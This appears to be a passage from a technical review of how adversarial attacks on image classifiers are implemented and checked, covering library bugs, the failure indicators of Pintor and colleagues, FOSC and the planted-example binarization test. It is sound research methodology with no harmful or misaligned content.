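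On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% for FGSM at ε = 0.3. Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. Chance cannot explain the gap, because when he ran DEEPSEC's code 16 times, the mean success rate was 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. For JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, DEEPSEC reported 76%, while the existing implementation in CleverHans reached 95%.

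The defence was adversarial training, but DEEPSEC used a smaller network than the method specifies, trained for 20 passes over the data instead of 83, and mixed in unaltered images. It then ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above this one, contradicting earlier results.

DEEPSEC's comparison of defences would have been flawed even with correct code. It described its test as white-box, but it computed its adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them against each defence. It also averaged the results over attacks and over threat models, although a real attacker would use the attack that works best. In one experiment, an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.6 succeeded less often than one limited to 0.2. A program that checked whether attack success ever falls as the budget grows would have caught this.

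DEEPSEC reversed the ranking of two attacks by computing their success rates over different numbers of examples. Both attacks target the class that the model rates least likely, LLC in a single step and ILLC over many steps. Against adversarial training, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC. But it tested the defense only on examples that had already fooled the undefended model, 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC, so LLC succeeded about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

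Carlini accepts writing attacks from scratch, which can help confirm published results, but he advises comparing the new code with existing implementations afterwards. DEEPSEC's developers had not done so, although CleverHans already contained correct versions of everything he examined.

### What an optimality score leaves open

AttackBench follows much of this advice, but it generally runs each attack with the library's default settings, changing only the number of steps to fit the budget. Changing one other parameter may therefore be enough to improve a low score, and an attack that scored well may do worse when an evaluator runs it differently. Torchattacks sets APGD to ten steps by default, as few as in the flawed evaluation of Ensemble Diversity.

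The benchmark also covers only untargeted, gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so its scores don't help evaluators choose jailbreaks or black-box attacks that work without gradients. Because the score averages over all budgets up to ε₀, it does not show how well an attack works at the ε in an evaluator's threat model.

The pooled best attack is only the best result found so far. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples, all their scores are too high. This could happen with the gradient-masking model in AttackBench, which uses k-Winners-Take-All. Tramèr and colleagues broke that defence by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations. AttackBench allows an attack only a tenth as many passes for an entire image, and its pool contains no gradient-free attacks. APGD scores between 93% and 96% on this model in ℓ∞, but the true optimum may be well below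 the pooled curve.

Averaging an attack's scores over models can hide its failures on unusual defences, which are often the ones that need testing. Under the ℓ2 norm, AdvLib's version of the minimum-norm attack FAB scores 95.6% on the adversarially trained model and 1.2% on the gradient-masking one. Someone evaluating an unfamiliar defence cannot tell from the global ranking which result to expect.

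Since the models and test images are public, a developer could also tune an attack to them. Cinà and colleagues suggest checking for this by running submitted attacks on a hidden set of images.

### Whether the libraries have fixed the faults

Library developers fix mistakes, so a report should give the library's version number as well as its name. ART 1.14.0 introduced a cross-entropy loss for APGD that received the predictions and the true labels in the wrong order. Version 1.14.1 corrected this, according to the *Releases* page of Trusted-AI, the group that maintains ART.

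Trusted-AI's *ART 1.19.2* notes describe a later repair for models that locate objects in images. Computing a loss or gradient had been altering part of the model's internal state, which made the gradients inaccurate and gradually changed the model during the attack. A program could detect this kind of fault by comparing the model's stored values before and after a run.

ART's five restarts are a design choice, and the developers show little sign of having reconsidered it. Neither the notes for 1.19.2 nor Trusted-AI's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.0* notes list a change to APGD's restarts. Two more releases followed, the latest in July 2025. An evaluator can avoid the uncertainty by explicitly setting the number of restarts, the loss and the number of steps.

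The benchmark's developers have since turned it into an installable package, Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues' *AttackBenchLib*. Evaluators can use it to run attacks from several libraries on their own model and compare the results, instead of relying on a ranking from nine other models. Its coverage is still uneven. The wrapper for DeepRobust's version of DeepFool does not work yet, and DeepRobust runs only on Python 3.9, an old version. AdvLib, which supplies several of the top-ranked attacks, has to be installed separately, from source code.

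Even without the package, an evaluator can run two implementations of the same attack on a hundred images with identical settings. If one succeeds on many images where the other fails, the evaluator needs to investigate at least one of them before reporting either result. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may use the same unsuitable loss or fail because of the same masked gradients.

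## Detecting a failing attack from its run log

A correctly implemented attack can still fail on a particular model. The failure often shows in the attack's log of losses, gradients and predictions, but not in the final robust accuracy. Pintor and colleagues turned six warning signs into yes-or-no checks called failure indicators. Each check applies to a single image and has a suggested fix.

To compute all six, an evaluator has to log the loss and the predicted class at every step, not only the final image. Pintor and colleagues write the attack as a minimisation, so in their formulas a falling loss means the attack is making progress.

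### Gradients and noise, checked before the attack

The unavailable-gradients indicator looks for models that give the attack nothing to follow. A component such as JPEG compression may have no derivative, or the network's outputs may be so extreme that the gradient rounds to zero. The indicator fires if computing the gradient at the original image causes an error, or if

$$\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_\infty = 0 .$$

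The check needs no threshold. The usual fix is BPDA, which replaces the faulty component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the rounding happens in the final conversion of logits into probabilities, computing the loss directly from the logits is enough.

Undefended networks can have this fault too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that one network, a ResNet-20, answered with a confidence that rounded to exactly 1. On the first step of PGD, its gradient was zero for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles tested.

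A second ResNet-20, trained with additional borderline marks, had a zero gradient on only 23 of 500 filled bubbles. Pintor and colleagues compute this indicator on ten random images, but ten random filled bubbles would have had only a 38% chance of including at least one of the 23. With a hundred, the chance would have been 99%. The check needs only one gradient per image, so an evaluator has little reason to stop at ten.

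The indicator also does not detect gradients that are tiny but not zero. These do little harm to standard PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, but an attack that steps along the raw gradient will barely move.

A model can also have gradients that point in useless directions, because its output is random or changes erratically between neighbouring inputs. The unstable-predictions indicator draws s random neighbours of the image from within a small radius r and measures how much the loss varies. With L₀ as the loss at the image and Lᵢ as the loss at neighbour i,

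$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right).$$

Pintor and colleagues use 100 neighbours, a radius of 0.001 and a threshold of 10%. If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs from that by 0.3 on average at the neighbours, V is 0.3/2.0 = 15%, so the indicator fires. The repair is to average the loss with expectation over transformation (EoT).

Any threshold between 10% and 30% gives the same results on the models in the paper. V averaged 41% for k-Winners-Take-All and 100% for a defence that transforms its input at random, but less than 4% for the other seven models. Pintor and colleagues tested the indicator on these same models, so it may not separate other models as cleanly.

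Dividing by L₀ could cause false alarms on images that the model classifies very confidently. If the loss is 0.0001, a negligible change of 0.00002 gives V = 20%. Anyone re-implementing the check also has to choose how to draw the neighbours, because the paper's text describes a ball of radius r, while its pseudo-code uses a cube with sides of length r. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values, a random point in the cube is typically about 16 times as far from the image as one in the ball.

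### Checks on the attack's path

Once the attack has run, the silent-success indicator fires if the returned image is not adversarial but an earlier point on the attack's path was. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. All four returned the last point, whether or not it was adversarial. AutoAttack has a related problem when an evaluator computes the attack on a surrogate model. If it finds no adversarial example for the surrogate, it returns the original image and discards perturbations that might have worked on the target model.

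The fault affected 23% of images in the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All. Returning the best point would alone have cut robust accuracy on the 100 test images from 67% to about 44%. But if a model's outputs are random, a single wrong answer on the path may be luck, so an evaluator should query that point several times before counting it as a success.

The incomplete-optimisation indicator tests whether the attack stopped too early. It keeps the lowest loss found so far, written L̂, and asks how much of the total improvement came in the last k of n steps:

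$$D(x)=\frac{\hat L^{(n-k)}-\hat L^{(n)}}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}} .$$

With k = 10, the indicator fires if D is at least 1%. Suppose the lowest loss fell by 1.5 over the whole run and by 0.05 in the last ten steps. Then D is 0.05/1.5 = 3.3%, so the indicator fires, and the attack needs more steps or a larger step size.

In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 100% whenever the loss falls at all. The original evaluation of Ensemble Diversity used ten steps, and the indicator fired on every image. For runs this short, the indicator in effect sets a minimum number of steps.

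An alarm is harmless if the attack has already succeeded and the loss is just falling further. For example, the paper reports that D averaged 0.28% over ten images for an undefended network, with a standard deviation of 0.78%, so D must have exceeded 2% on at least one image. The main results list no alarm for that network, but PGD had fooled it on every image, so the alarm would not have mattered.

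The absence of a warning is less informative, because a loss that never changed also looks as if it has converged. D was zero under defensive distillation, which makes the gradient vanish. Adding steps to see whether the result changes, a common practice, has the same limit. In *PASA* (2024), a study of a method for detecting adversarial images, the researchers followed the advice of Pintor and colleagues and raised PGD from 40 steps to 100. The detectors they tested did not perform significantly worse. This is good evidence that 40 steps were enough for that attack, but not that it was the right attack to use.

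The transfer-failure indicator fires when an attack computed on a surrogate fools the surrogate but no point on its path fools the real target. In the evaluation of a defence based on JPEG compression, the attack did not account for the compression, and the indicator fired on 78% of images.

This check requires the evaluator to supply the complete defended model as the target. If the code leaves the compression out of both models, they are identical and the indicator does not trigger. It also misses attacks too weak to fool even the surrogate. The fix is to attack a model that includes every component of the defence, using a loss that accounts for all of them.

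### The unconstrained attack and the order of repairs

The last indicator, unconstrained failure, automates the 2019 checklist's test in which the attack runs without the projection step, so the perturbation's size has no limit. Any working attack should succeed under these conditions, and the indicator fires if the attack fails. The attack has then probably got stuck in a region where the loss is flat or at a poor local optimum, and the suggested repair is a different loss.

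The protocol applies the indicators in the following order.

1. Compute unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten random images. If either fires on even one image, apply BPDA or EoT.
2. Run the attack on all the images.
3. Check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. Make the repairs and repeat the attack on the affected images.
4. If none of these fires and the attack still fails, run the unconstrained attack on ten images. A failure on one of them is enough for an alarm.

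This order saves computation, because a full attack on a model without useful gradients is wasted. It also makes the later readings easier to trust. When predictions are unstable, the loss fluctuates for reasons unrelated to convergence, and Pintor and colleagues disregard the incomplete-optimisation value for such models in their threshold analysis.

Software can make some of the repairs automatically. A wrapper around the attack can keep the best point, and a loop can add steps until the loss settles. BPDA and EoT are only partly automatic. Their code is standard, but a person has to find the component at fault and choose a replacement for BPDA, or decide what kind of noise to average over and how many draws to take for EoT. For k-Winners-Take-All, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 random perturbations. They consider the repairs for transfer failure and unconstrained failure hard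 to automate, since both may require a new loss designed for the particular defence.

### Seven defences re-evaluated

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, applied the repairs and measured robust accuracy again. They also ran APGD with two losses, cross-entropy and DLR. The table gives the lower of the two APGD results.

| Defence | Main alarms in the original evaluation | Original attack | Better APGD | After repairs |
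|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% |
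| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression (attacked through a surrogate) | Transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Each figure comes from 100 test images, which is enough to show a fall from 67% to 9% but not to distinguish 1% from 3%. Even a result of 0% is compatible with a true figure of up to about 3%.

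For four of the defences, an evaluator who ran APGD with both losses and kept the better result would have reduced robust accuracy to 3% or less without any debugging. Running both losses mattered because the better one differed between defences. Against distillation, APGD left 99% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. Against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which tries to detect and reject adversarial images, it left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. The indicators helped most with the three remaining defences, where a ready-made attack failed because of noise or a component that has no derivative.

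After the repairs, two indicators still fired on k-Winners-Take-All: incomplete optimisation on 6% of images and unconstrained failure on two of ten. The remaining 9% robust accuracy may therefore still be too high. That would fit the result of Tramèr and colleagues, who broke the defence almost completely with ten times as many random draws.

Pintor and colleagues also tested two control models with PGD, using 100 steps of size 0.03. Robust accuracy was 0% for an ordinary network and 48% for an adversarially trained one, and no indicator fired on either. In other domains, no indicator fired for attacks on an Android malware detector and a speech recogniser. Three fired for an attack that had left MalConv, a Windows malware detector, with a robust accuracy of 26%.

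Six of the seven defences were known to have flawed evaluations, so these results show that the indicators can detect faults that experts had mostly found already. The results are weak evidence of how often the indicators would miss a fault or raise a false alarm on new work. Pintor and colleagues chose low thresholds because they consider a missed fault far worse than a false alarm.

Other researchers have used the indicators as one check among several. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes running them on PGD attacks against very large networks and adding AutoAttack for a more diverse set of attacks. AutoAttack now prints simpler warnings about randomness and zero gradients.

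### An alarm on all six robust models

Pintor and colleagues then applied the indicators to six defences from leading conferences, using only the two versions of APGD as attacks. Five of the defences were on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. None of the first five indicators fired, but the unconstrained-failure indicator fired for every model. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

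| Model | Robust accuracy (cross-entropy / DLR) | Unconstrained failures out of 10 (cross-entropy / DLR) |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz et al. | 90% / 90% | 10 / 10 |
| Carmon et al. | 59% / 55% | 4 / 3 |
| Sehwag et al. | 62% / 57% | 4 / 4 |
| Wu et al. | 62% / 59% | 4 / 3 |
| Ding et al. | 47% / 49% | 2 / 2 |
| Rebuffi et al. | 64% / 65% | 4 / 5 |

The alarms show a weakness in the unconstrained attack, which failed on images where success was certainly possible. It is less clear whether they show a fault in the reported robust accuracy. That figure covers only perturbations of at most 8/255, and an attack may search this small region well but fail when the perturbation size is unlimited.

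The ballot classifiers show that such an alarm can indicate a serious problem. Mahmood and colleagues noticed that three of their networks kept some robustness even against unbounded perturbations. In two of them, the cause was the zero gradient, which would have undermined an attack at any budget. They fixed the problem by changing the loss to DLR, which normally requires at least three classes. Their two-class version is similar to the loss in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The gradient and noise indicators did not flag the six robust models, however, so the same explanation is unlikely for them.

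The settings of the unconstrained attack can also cause an alarm. Pintor and colleagues remove the projection but otherwise keep the original algorithm. In the evaluation of Ensemble Diversity, ten steps of 0.003 could move a pixel by at most 0.03, which is less than the original budget of 0.031. The unconstrained attack therefore could not leave the permitted region, and the alarm was only further evidence that there were too few steps. The attack on the control models had much more room, because 100 steps of 0.03 can move a pixel by 3, or three times the full range of pixel values.

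The lack of an alarm on the adversarially trained control is hard to compare with the alarms on the six models, because the control was attacked with PGD using large fixed steps, while the others were attacked with APGD, which reduces its step size when progress slows. Dropping the projection also lets the attack produce pixel values outside the valid range, and a network may respond oddly to them.

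An evaluator could first attack the six models with the control's settings, allowing any change that leaves a valid image. If the alarms stopped, the original settings probably caused them. If they continued, the attack would have a problem with these models that deserves investigation. The decisive test is at the original budget of 8/255, where the evaluator could take the images still classified correctly after the attack and try other losses, more random starts and attacks designed for the defence. A large fall in robust accuracy would confirm the fault. If a varied set of strong attacks changed the figure by only a point or two, the alarm would be false for the published result.

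Pintor and colleagues did not report such attacks on these six models, so their verdict of unreliable goes further than the evidence. For all six, the two losses gave results within five points of each other, whereas the flawed evaluations in the first table were wrong by 32 to 94 points. The model of Stutz and colleagues is the most suspicious, because the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images. The defence is meant to reject inputs on which the model has low confidence, so an attack that only tries to cause a wrong label may produce images that the model rejects. The natural next test would be a loss that also rewards high confidence.

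### Measuring how far an attack is from convergence

The incomplete-optimisation indicator compares late progress with earlier progress, so it needs the history of the run. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that needs only the current point and its gradient. They called it the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss within the budget if the loss changed at a constant rate in each direction. Here the attack is maximising the loss, as PGD normally does. For an original image x₀ and a point xₖ on the path,

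$$c(x_k)=\max_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle x-x_k,\nabla L(x_k)\rangle=\epsilon\|\nabla L(x_k)\|_1-\langle x_k-x_0,\nabla L(x_k)\rangle .$$

The first term on the right is the largest gain available from the original image, and the second is the gain from the current perturbation. For a two-pixel image with a budget of 0.03 and a gradient of (2, −1), the largest gain is 0.03 × (2 + 1) = 0.09. A perturbation of (0.03, 0.01) achieves 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, so FOSC is 0.04. The first pixel is at its limit, but the second has moved the wrong way. Moving it from 0.01 to −0.03 would gain the missing 0.04 and bring FOSC to zero.

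The gradient in this example is not zero when the attack has converged, because the budget stops the attack from going further. Wang and colleagues therefore rejected gradient size as a measure of convergence. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) nevertheless gives the name FOSC to a masking detector that computes an average gradient norm and raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.1.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a small adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. They ran ten steps of PGD on the test images and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. The attack succeeded more often in groups with lower FOSC. They also tracked 20 images through the attack. FOSC fell towards zero for all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A single threshold could therefore work for many images if it were set on FOSC rather than on the loss.

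Such a limit would not work for every attack, because multiplying the loss by ten also multiplies FOSC by ten. The formula also omits the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. If a pixel is already white and the gradient points towards brighter values, FOSC includes a gain that the attack cannot achieve. An evaluator can correct this by restricting the maximum to valid images.

FOSC is zero either when every pixel that affects the loss has reached the best edge of its allowed range or when the gradient is zero. An attack that never leaves the original image because a distilled network's gradient is zero would therefore score as perfectly converged. A program that uses FOSC must also check the gradient.

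A high FOSC can also be a sign of gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024; ICLR 2025) used FOSC to study TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. TRADES trains a network to classify the original images correctly and adds a penalty, weighted by a number β, if small perturbations change its predictions. In some training runs, the network had much higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Small batches, a low β, a high learning rate and more classes all made this more likely.

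In the affected runs FOSC rose sharply, which means PGD was stopping well short of the best perturbation its gradient pointed to. The researchers attribute the inflated accuracy to gradient masking. Some runs later recovered on their own. To encourage recovery, the researchers recommend adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold. This repair changes the model, whereas those of Pintor and colleagues improve the attack.

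The problem appears in some training runs and not in others, so a sound result for one TRADES network does not mean that the result for another trained by the same method is also sound. Researchers often save several versions of a network during training and keep the one with the highest accuracy under a short PGD attack, which can make the problem worse because it favours any version that masks its gradients. Computing FOSC on each saved version would take little compute and could prevent this, provided that a stronger attack then confirms the choice.

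### Attack paths as a measure of robustness

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, warns against judging a model's robustness from the attack's path itself. He trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. He then recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

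| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule recorded the loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks at ε = 0.1, where their robust accuracy differs by only about two points. As one would expect with so small a gap, the curves looked alike, ending at average values of 0.388 and 0.440. He concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the networks' robust accuracy differs by 60 points at ε = 0.2. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a loss curve recorded at one budget can fail to reveal a collapse in robust accuracy at a larger one.

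The gradients provide better evidence for his conclusion. Durgule measured how closely successive gradients aligned, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Both networks had nearly the same robust accuracy at the budget used for this measurement, but the one trained at 0.2 was far more robust at the larger budget. A program that treated inconsistent gradients as a fault would have flagged the more robust network.

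Durgule found the number of steps before the first misclassification more informative. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while many images were still classified correctly after all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. This measure is close to robust accuracy, since both count the images that survive the attack. It also separates the two adversarially trained networks less clearly than he suggests. Based on his accuracy figures, about 85% of correctly classified images survive on one and 89% on the other at ε = 0.1, so the two distributions of step counts must be mostly the same.

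An automated check should therefore treat the path as better evidence about the attack than about the model. If the loss is still improving, that is a reason to run PGD for longer, whatever the model's true robustness, but a smooth curve is not a reason to raise the robustness estimate. Durgule's experiment cannot show how reliably path measurements detect a failing attack, because none of his three networks was known to mask its gradients and he did not compare PGD with a stronger suite of attacks.

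## Testing the attack on a model with planted adversarial examples

An evaluator can test whether an attack finds adversarial examples that exist by running it on a model known to have them. A run log shows only whether the attack behaved normally. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a planted-example test called the binarization test. It changes the last layer of the defended model so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the budget, and then runs the original attack. If the attack often fails on this model, it is too weak to support a claim that the real defence is robust.

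The idea for this test comes from software engineering, where a unit test runs code on an input whose correct result is known. Zimmermann and colleagues also compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof. Critics usually have to break a defence before anyone accepts that its evaluation was flawed, which is like having to disprove a theorem instead of pointing to an error in its proof. A failed planted-example test is like an error in the proof. The defence may still be robust, but the evaluation is not good evidence that it is.

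### How the test plants an example

An image classifier usually has two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, and a linear readout turns those numbers into a score for each class. The binarization test keeps the feature extractor f* and trains a new readout g for each test image x.

1. Inner points: sample many slightly perturbed copies of x from inside the allowed region, and add x itself.
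2. Boundary points: sample one or more copies at a distance of exactly ε from x.
3. Features: run all these points through f*.
4. New readout: train g to label the inner points 0 and the boundary points 1.
5. Check: if g misclassifies any of these points, skip the image.
6. Attack: run the original attack from x on the new model, h(x) = g(f*(x)), and record whether it finds a point within the budget that h labels 1.

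Because h labels the original image 0 and a boundary point 1, the boundary point is an adversarial example by construction. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 test images. For most defences they sampled 999 inner points and one boundary point per image, with a gap of 0.05ε between the two groups. They took the boundary point from a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel value changes by the full ε. They also rescaled the new readout so that its logits covered the same range as the originals. Otherwise, the test might have removed a fault caused by very large or very small logits.

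Some defences need a modified version of the test. One such defence in the study combines several readouts, so the researchers trained several two-class readouts to replace them. A defence that classifies images by their nearest neighbours would need a nearest-neighbour version of g. A suitable replacement may be hard or impossible to construct for classifiers built on generative models.

### Setting the difficulty

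A high score is weak evidence of a strong attack if the planted examples are easy to find by chance. The test therefore also runs a random attack, which samples points within the perturbation budget and makes about as many queries as the real attack. In the experiments it tried 400 points per image, half from the interior of the allowed region and half from its corners. Including corners raised its success rate considerably, probably because some readouts had learned to respond to strong noise in general instead of one particular corner.

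Three settings control the difficulty. Adding inner points makes the test harder, because the readout learns to label more of the region 0, while adding boundary points makes it easier, because there are more planted examples to find. The third setting is the position of the decision boundary. If the readout gives the planted example a score of 5 and the closest inner point a score of 2, any threshold between 2 and 5 separates them. With a threshold of 2.5, many random points may count as adversarial, while a threshold of 4.997 leaves only points that score nearly as high as the planted one. Zimmermann and colleagues placed the threshold 99.9% of the way from the inner point's score to the planted example's, which is 4.997 in this example.

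They show the effect on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, using three attacks of known strength. The original PGD attack left robust accuracy at 32.32%, APGD at 8.16% and FAB, a minimum-norm attack, at 0.71%. As the threshold moved closer to the planted example, the success rates of PGD, APGD and the random attack fell, but FAB still found every planted example. At a suitable difficulty, the test could therefore distinguish FAB from the two weaker attacks.

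A test can also be too hard, since even a good attack will fail if the planted examples are harder to find than those of the real defence. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest configuration and relax it until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. If the attack never reaches that success rate, it fails the test. Otherwise, the evaluator compares its score with that of the random attack, and it passes only if the gap is large.

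The study's pass mark is a score of 0.95. With 512 images, the sampling error at that score is about ±2 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably distinguish 0.94 from 0.96. More seriously, evaluators can adjust the difficulty until their own attack passes. The only safeguard is the comparison with random search, and the paper doesn't specify how far the attack must outperform it. A score of 0.97 is good evidence if random search succeeds on 10% of images, but almost worthless if it succeeds on 90%. Anyone reporting a pass should give the attack's score, the random search score and the settings.

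### Regular and inverted tests for detectors

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack must both change the classifier's answer and avoid rejection. In the regular version of the test, the evaluator redraws each boundary point until the detector accepts it, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. Some attacks also need accepted images from the other class to imitate. The evaluator supplies these by sampling points outside the budget, at 1.75ε in the experiments, and training the readout to label them 1 as well.

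An attack that ignores the detector can still pass this version, because the detector was designed for the original classification task and may reject almost nothing in the new one. The inverted version prevents this by reversing the detector's decision. The planted example is now a point that the detector flags, and the attack has to find an input that changes the label and is flagged. An attack that ignores the detector has no way to steer towards such inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues require a pass on both versions and use the lower of the two scores.

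### Eleven of thirteen flawed evaluations flagged

The study covered thirteen published defences, three of them with detectors. Earlier studies, some by members of the same team, had broken eleven, including k-Winners-Take-All, EMPIR and Mixup Inference. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two, so they could test two attacks on each defence, the one from the original evaluation and a stronger one that had reduced robust accuracy by at least 12%.

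| Attack | Failed the test | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 2 |
| Stronger | 4 | 9 |

The two newly broken defences are the most informative cases, because nobody knew beforehand that their evaluations were wrong.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a network under the guidance of a teacher model and reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%. Their attack scored 0.04 on the test, missing the planted example in 96% of images, so Zimmermann and colleagues inspected the code. They found that the batch normalisation layers were not frozen. These layers rescale a network's internal values using a mean and a variance. During training they calculate both from the current batch of images, but afterwards they should use fixed, stored values. In this evaluation the mean and variance kept changing, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Freezing the layers and increasing PGD from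 20 steps to 75 raised the test score to 1.0. The same attack reduced the original defence's robust accuracy to at most 1%. The paper does not report the two changes separately, so how much of the improvement came from the extra steps is unknown.

Yang and colleagues proposed a detector that uses the network's earlier activations to identify adversarial images, and reported a robust accuracy of 99%. Their attack targeted only the classifier, and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a version of PGD designed both to fool the classifier and to make the image's features resemble those of a normal image, so that the detector would accept it. This attack scored 0.99 on the test and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

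The two original attacks that passed are missed faults, although the paper calls them false positives. One came from the evaluation of EMPIR. The attack itself worked, but the evaluation code set it to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could push it back to the correct class and so raise the measured robust accuracy. The planted model classifies every original image correctly, so predicted and true labels are always the same and the mistake has no effect. A simple additional check would be to look for images that the model misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it. If the model is deterministic, a correctly scored evaluation should have none.

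The other missed fault was in the evaluation of a defence by Zhang and Wang, where the test was too easy. Random search found planted examples in more than 75% of images, even though the researchers had used 9,999 inner points instead of 999. They suggest that many more inner points might make the test hard enough. By their procedure, this result is better described as inconclusive than as a pass, because a high score means little when random search does this well.

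The four stronger attacks that failed the test are harder to interpret. The paper's abstract states that the stronger attacks pass, but they do so for only seven of the eleven flagged defences. All four had broken their targets, which was enough to refute a claim of robustness, but they were probably not the best possible attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had noted that their attack on Mixup Inference could be improved, and two of the others were standard attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. For the fourth, the only evidence that a better attack exists is the low test score.

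The study provides little information about false alarms. None of its thirteen defences was as robust as reported, so it contains no sound evaluation of a robust model that the test could have wrongly flagged. Running the test with a strong attack on several adversarially trained networks would fill this gap.

### Active tests compared with run-log checks

Zimmermann and colleagues call their test active because it gives the attack a new task. They call the 2019 checklist and the failure indicators of Pintor and colleagues passive because these check for signs that an evaluation has gone wrong.

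| | Run-log checks | Planted-example test |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Losses, gradients and predictions from the run, plus a few extra runs on ten images | Access to the model's features, a readout that can be retrained and another run of the attack |
| Attacks covered | Gradient-based attacks | In principle any attack, including black-box and transfer attacks |
| What it reports | A particular fault, usually with a repair | A score, without a cause |
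| Typical missed fault | A weak attack whose log looks normal | A sound attack used with the wrong labels |

The planted-example test takes more compute. With 999 inner points and one boundary point, it needs about 1,000 forward passes per image before the attack starts, whereas 100 steps of PGD take about 200 passes in total. The evaluator may then have to repeat the attack at several difficulty levels. The whole study took about 2,500 hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or roughly 190 hours per defence.

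Passive checks can be enough when the errors are severe. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines Sabre, a defence that cleans up its input before classifying it. A leading security conference had accepted the Sabre paper, although a correct evaluation could not have produced its results. On a speech dataset, for example, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. The evaluation code wrapped the defence in BPDA, which replaced a useful gradient with a poor approximation. Removing the wrapper and running 100 steps reduced robust accuracy on MNIST to 0%.

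The developers then released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini broke each of them by changing a single line or setting. One version rounded the inputs in a way that made the gradient exactly zero, which the unavailable-gradients indicator checks for. Another used a faulty rounding function whose nonzero gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. A check for zero gradients would have missed this fault, but PGD would have moved away from a planted example too, so a planted-example test should have caught it, though nobody appears to have run one.

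Passive checks also miss less obvious faults. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) examined two leading defences that generally passed the gradient-masking tests proposed by Athalye and colleagues, and found signs that they might still mask their gradients. A log check could also have missed the fault in the Sarkar evaluation, because a model whose statistics change during the attack can still have non-zero gradients and a loss that levels off.

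A low planted-example score does not identify the fault, and in the Sarkar case the researchers had to read the code to find it. An evaluator can therefore first repair any faults found in the log, then use planted examples to test whether the repaired attack is strong enough.

### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

An attack that finds the planted adversarial examples may still fail on the real defence, because the planted model has a simpler task. Both models use the same feature extractor, but the planted model's readout has only two classes, weak noise and strong noise, while the real model has ten, including cats and dogs. The real model's adversarial examples may lie in directions that are harder for the attack to follow.

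Replacing the readout can also hide faults. If a defence masks gradients in its final layer, replacing that layer may remove the masking too, unless the new readout reproduces the same mechanism. Some attacks also have to be changed to run on two classes. The DLR loss, for example, normally needs at least three. If an evaluator substitutes another loss for the test, the test no longer checks the attack used to produce the published figure.

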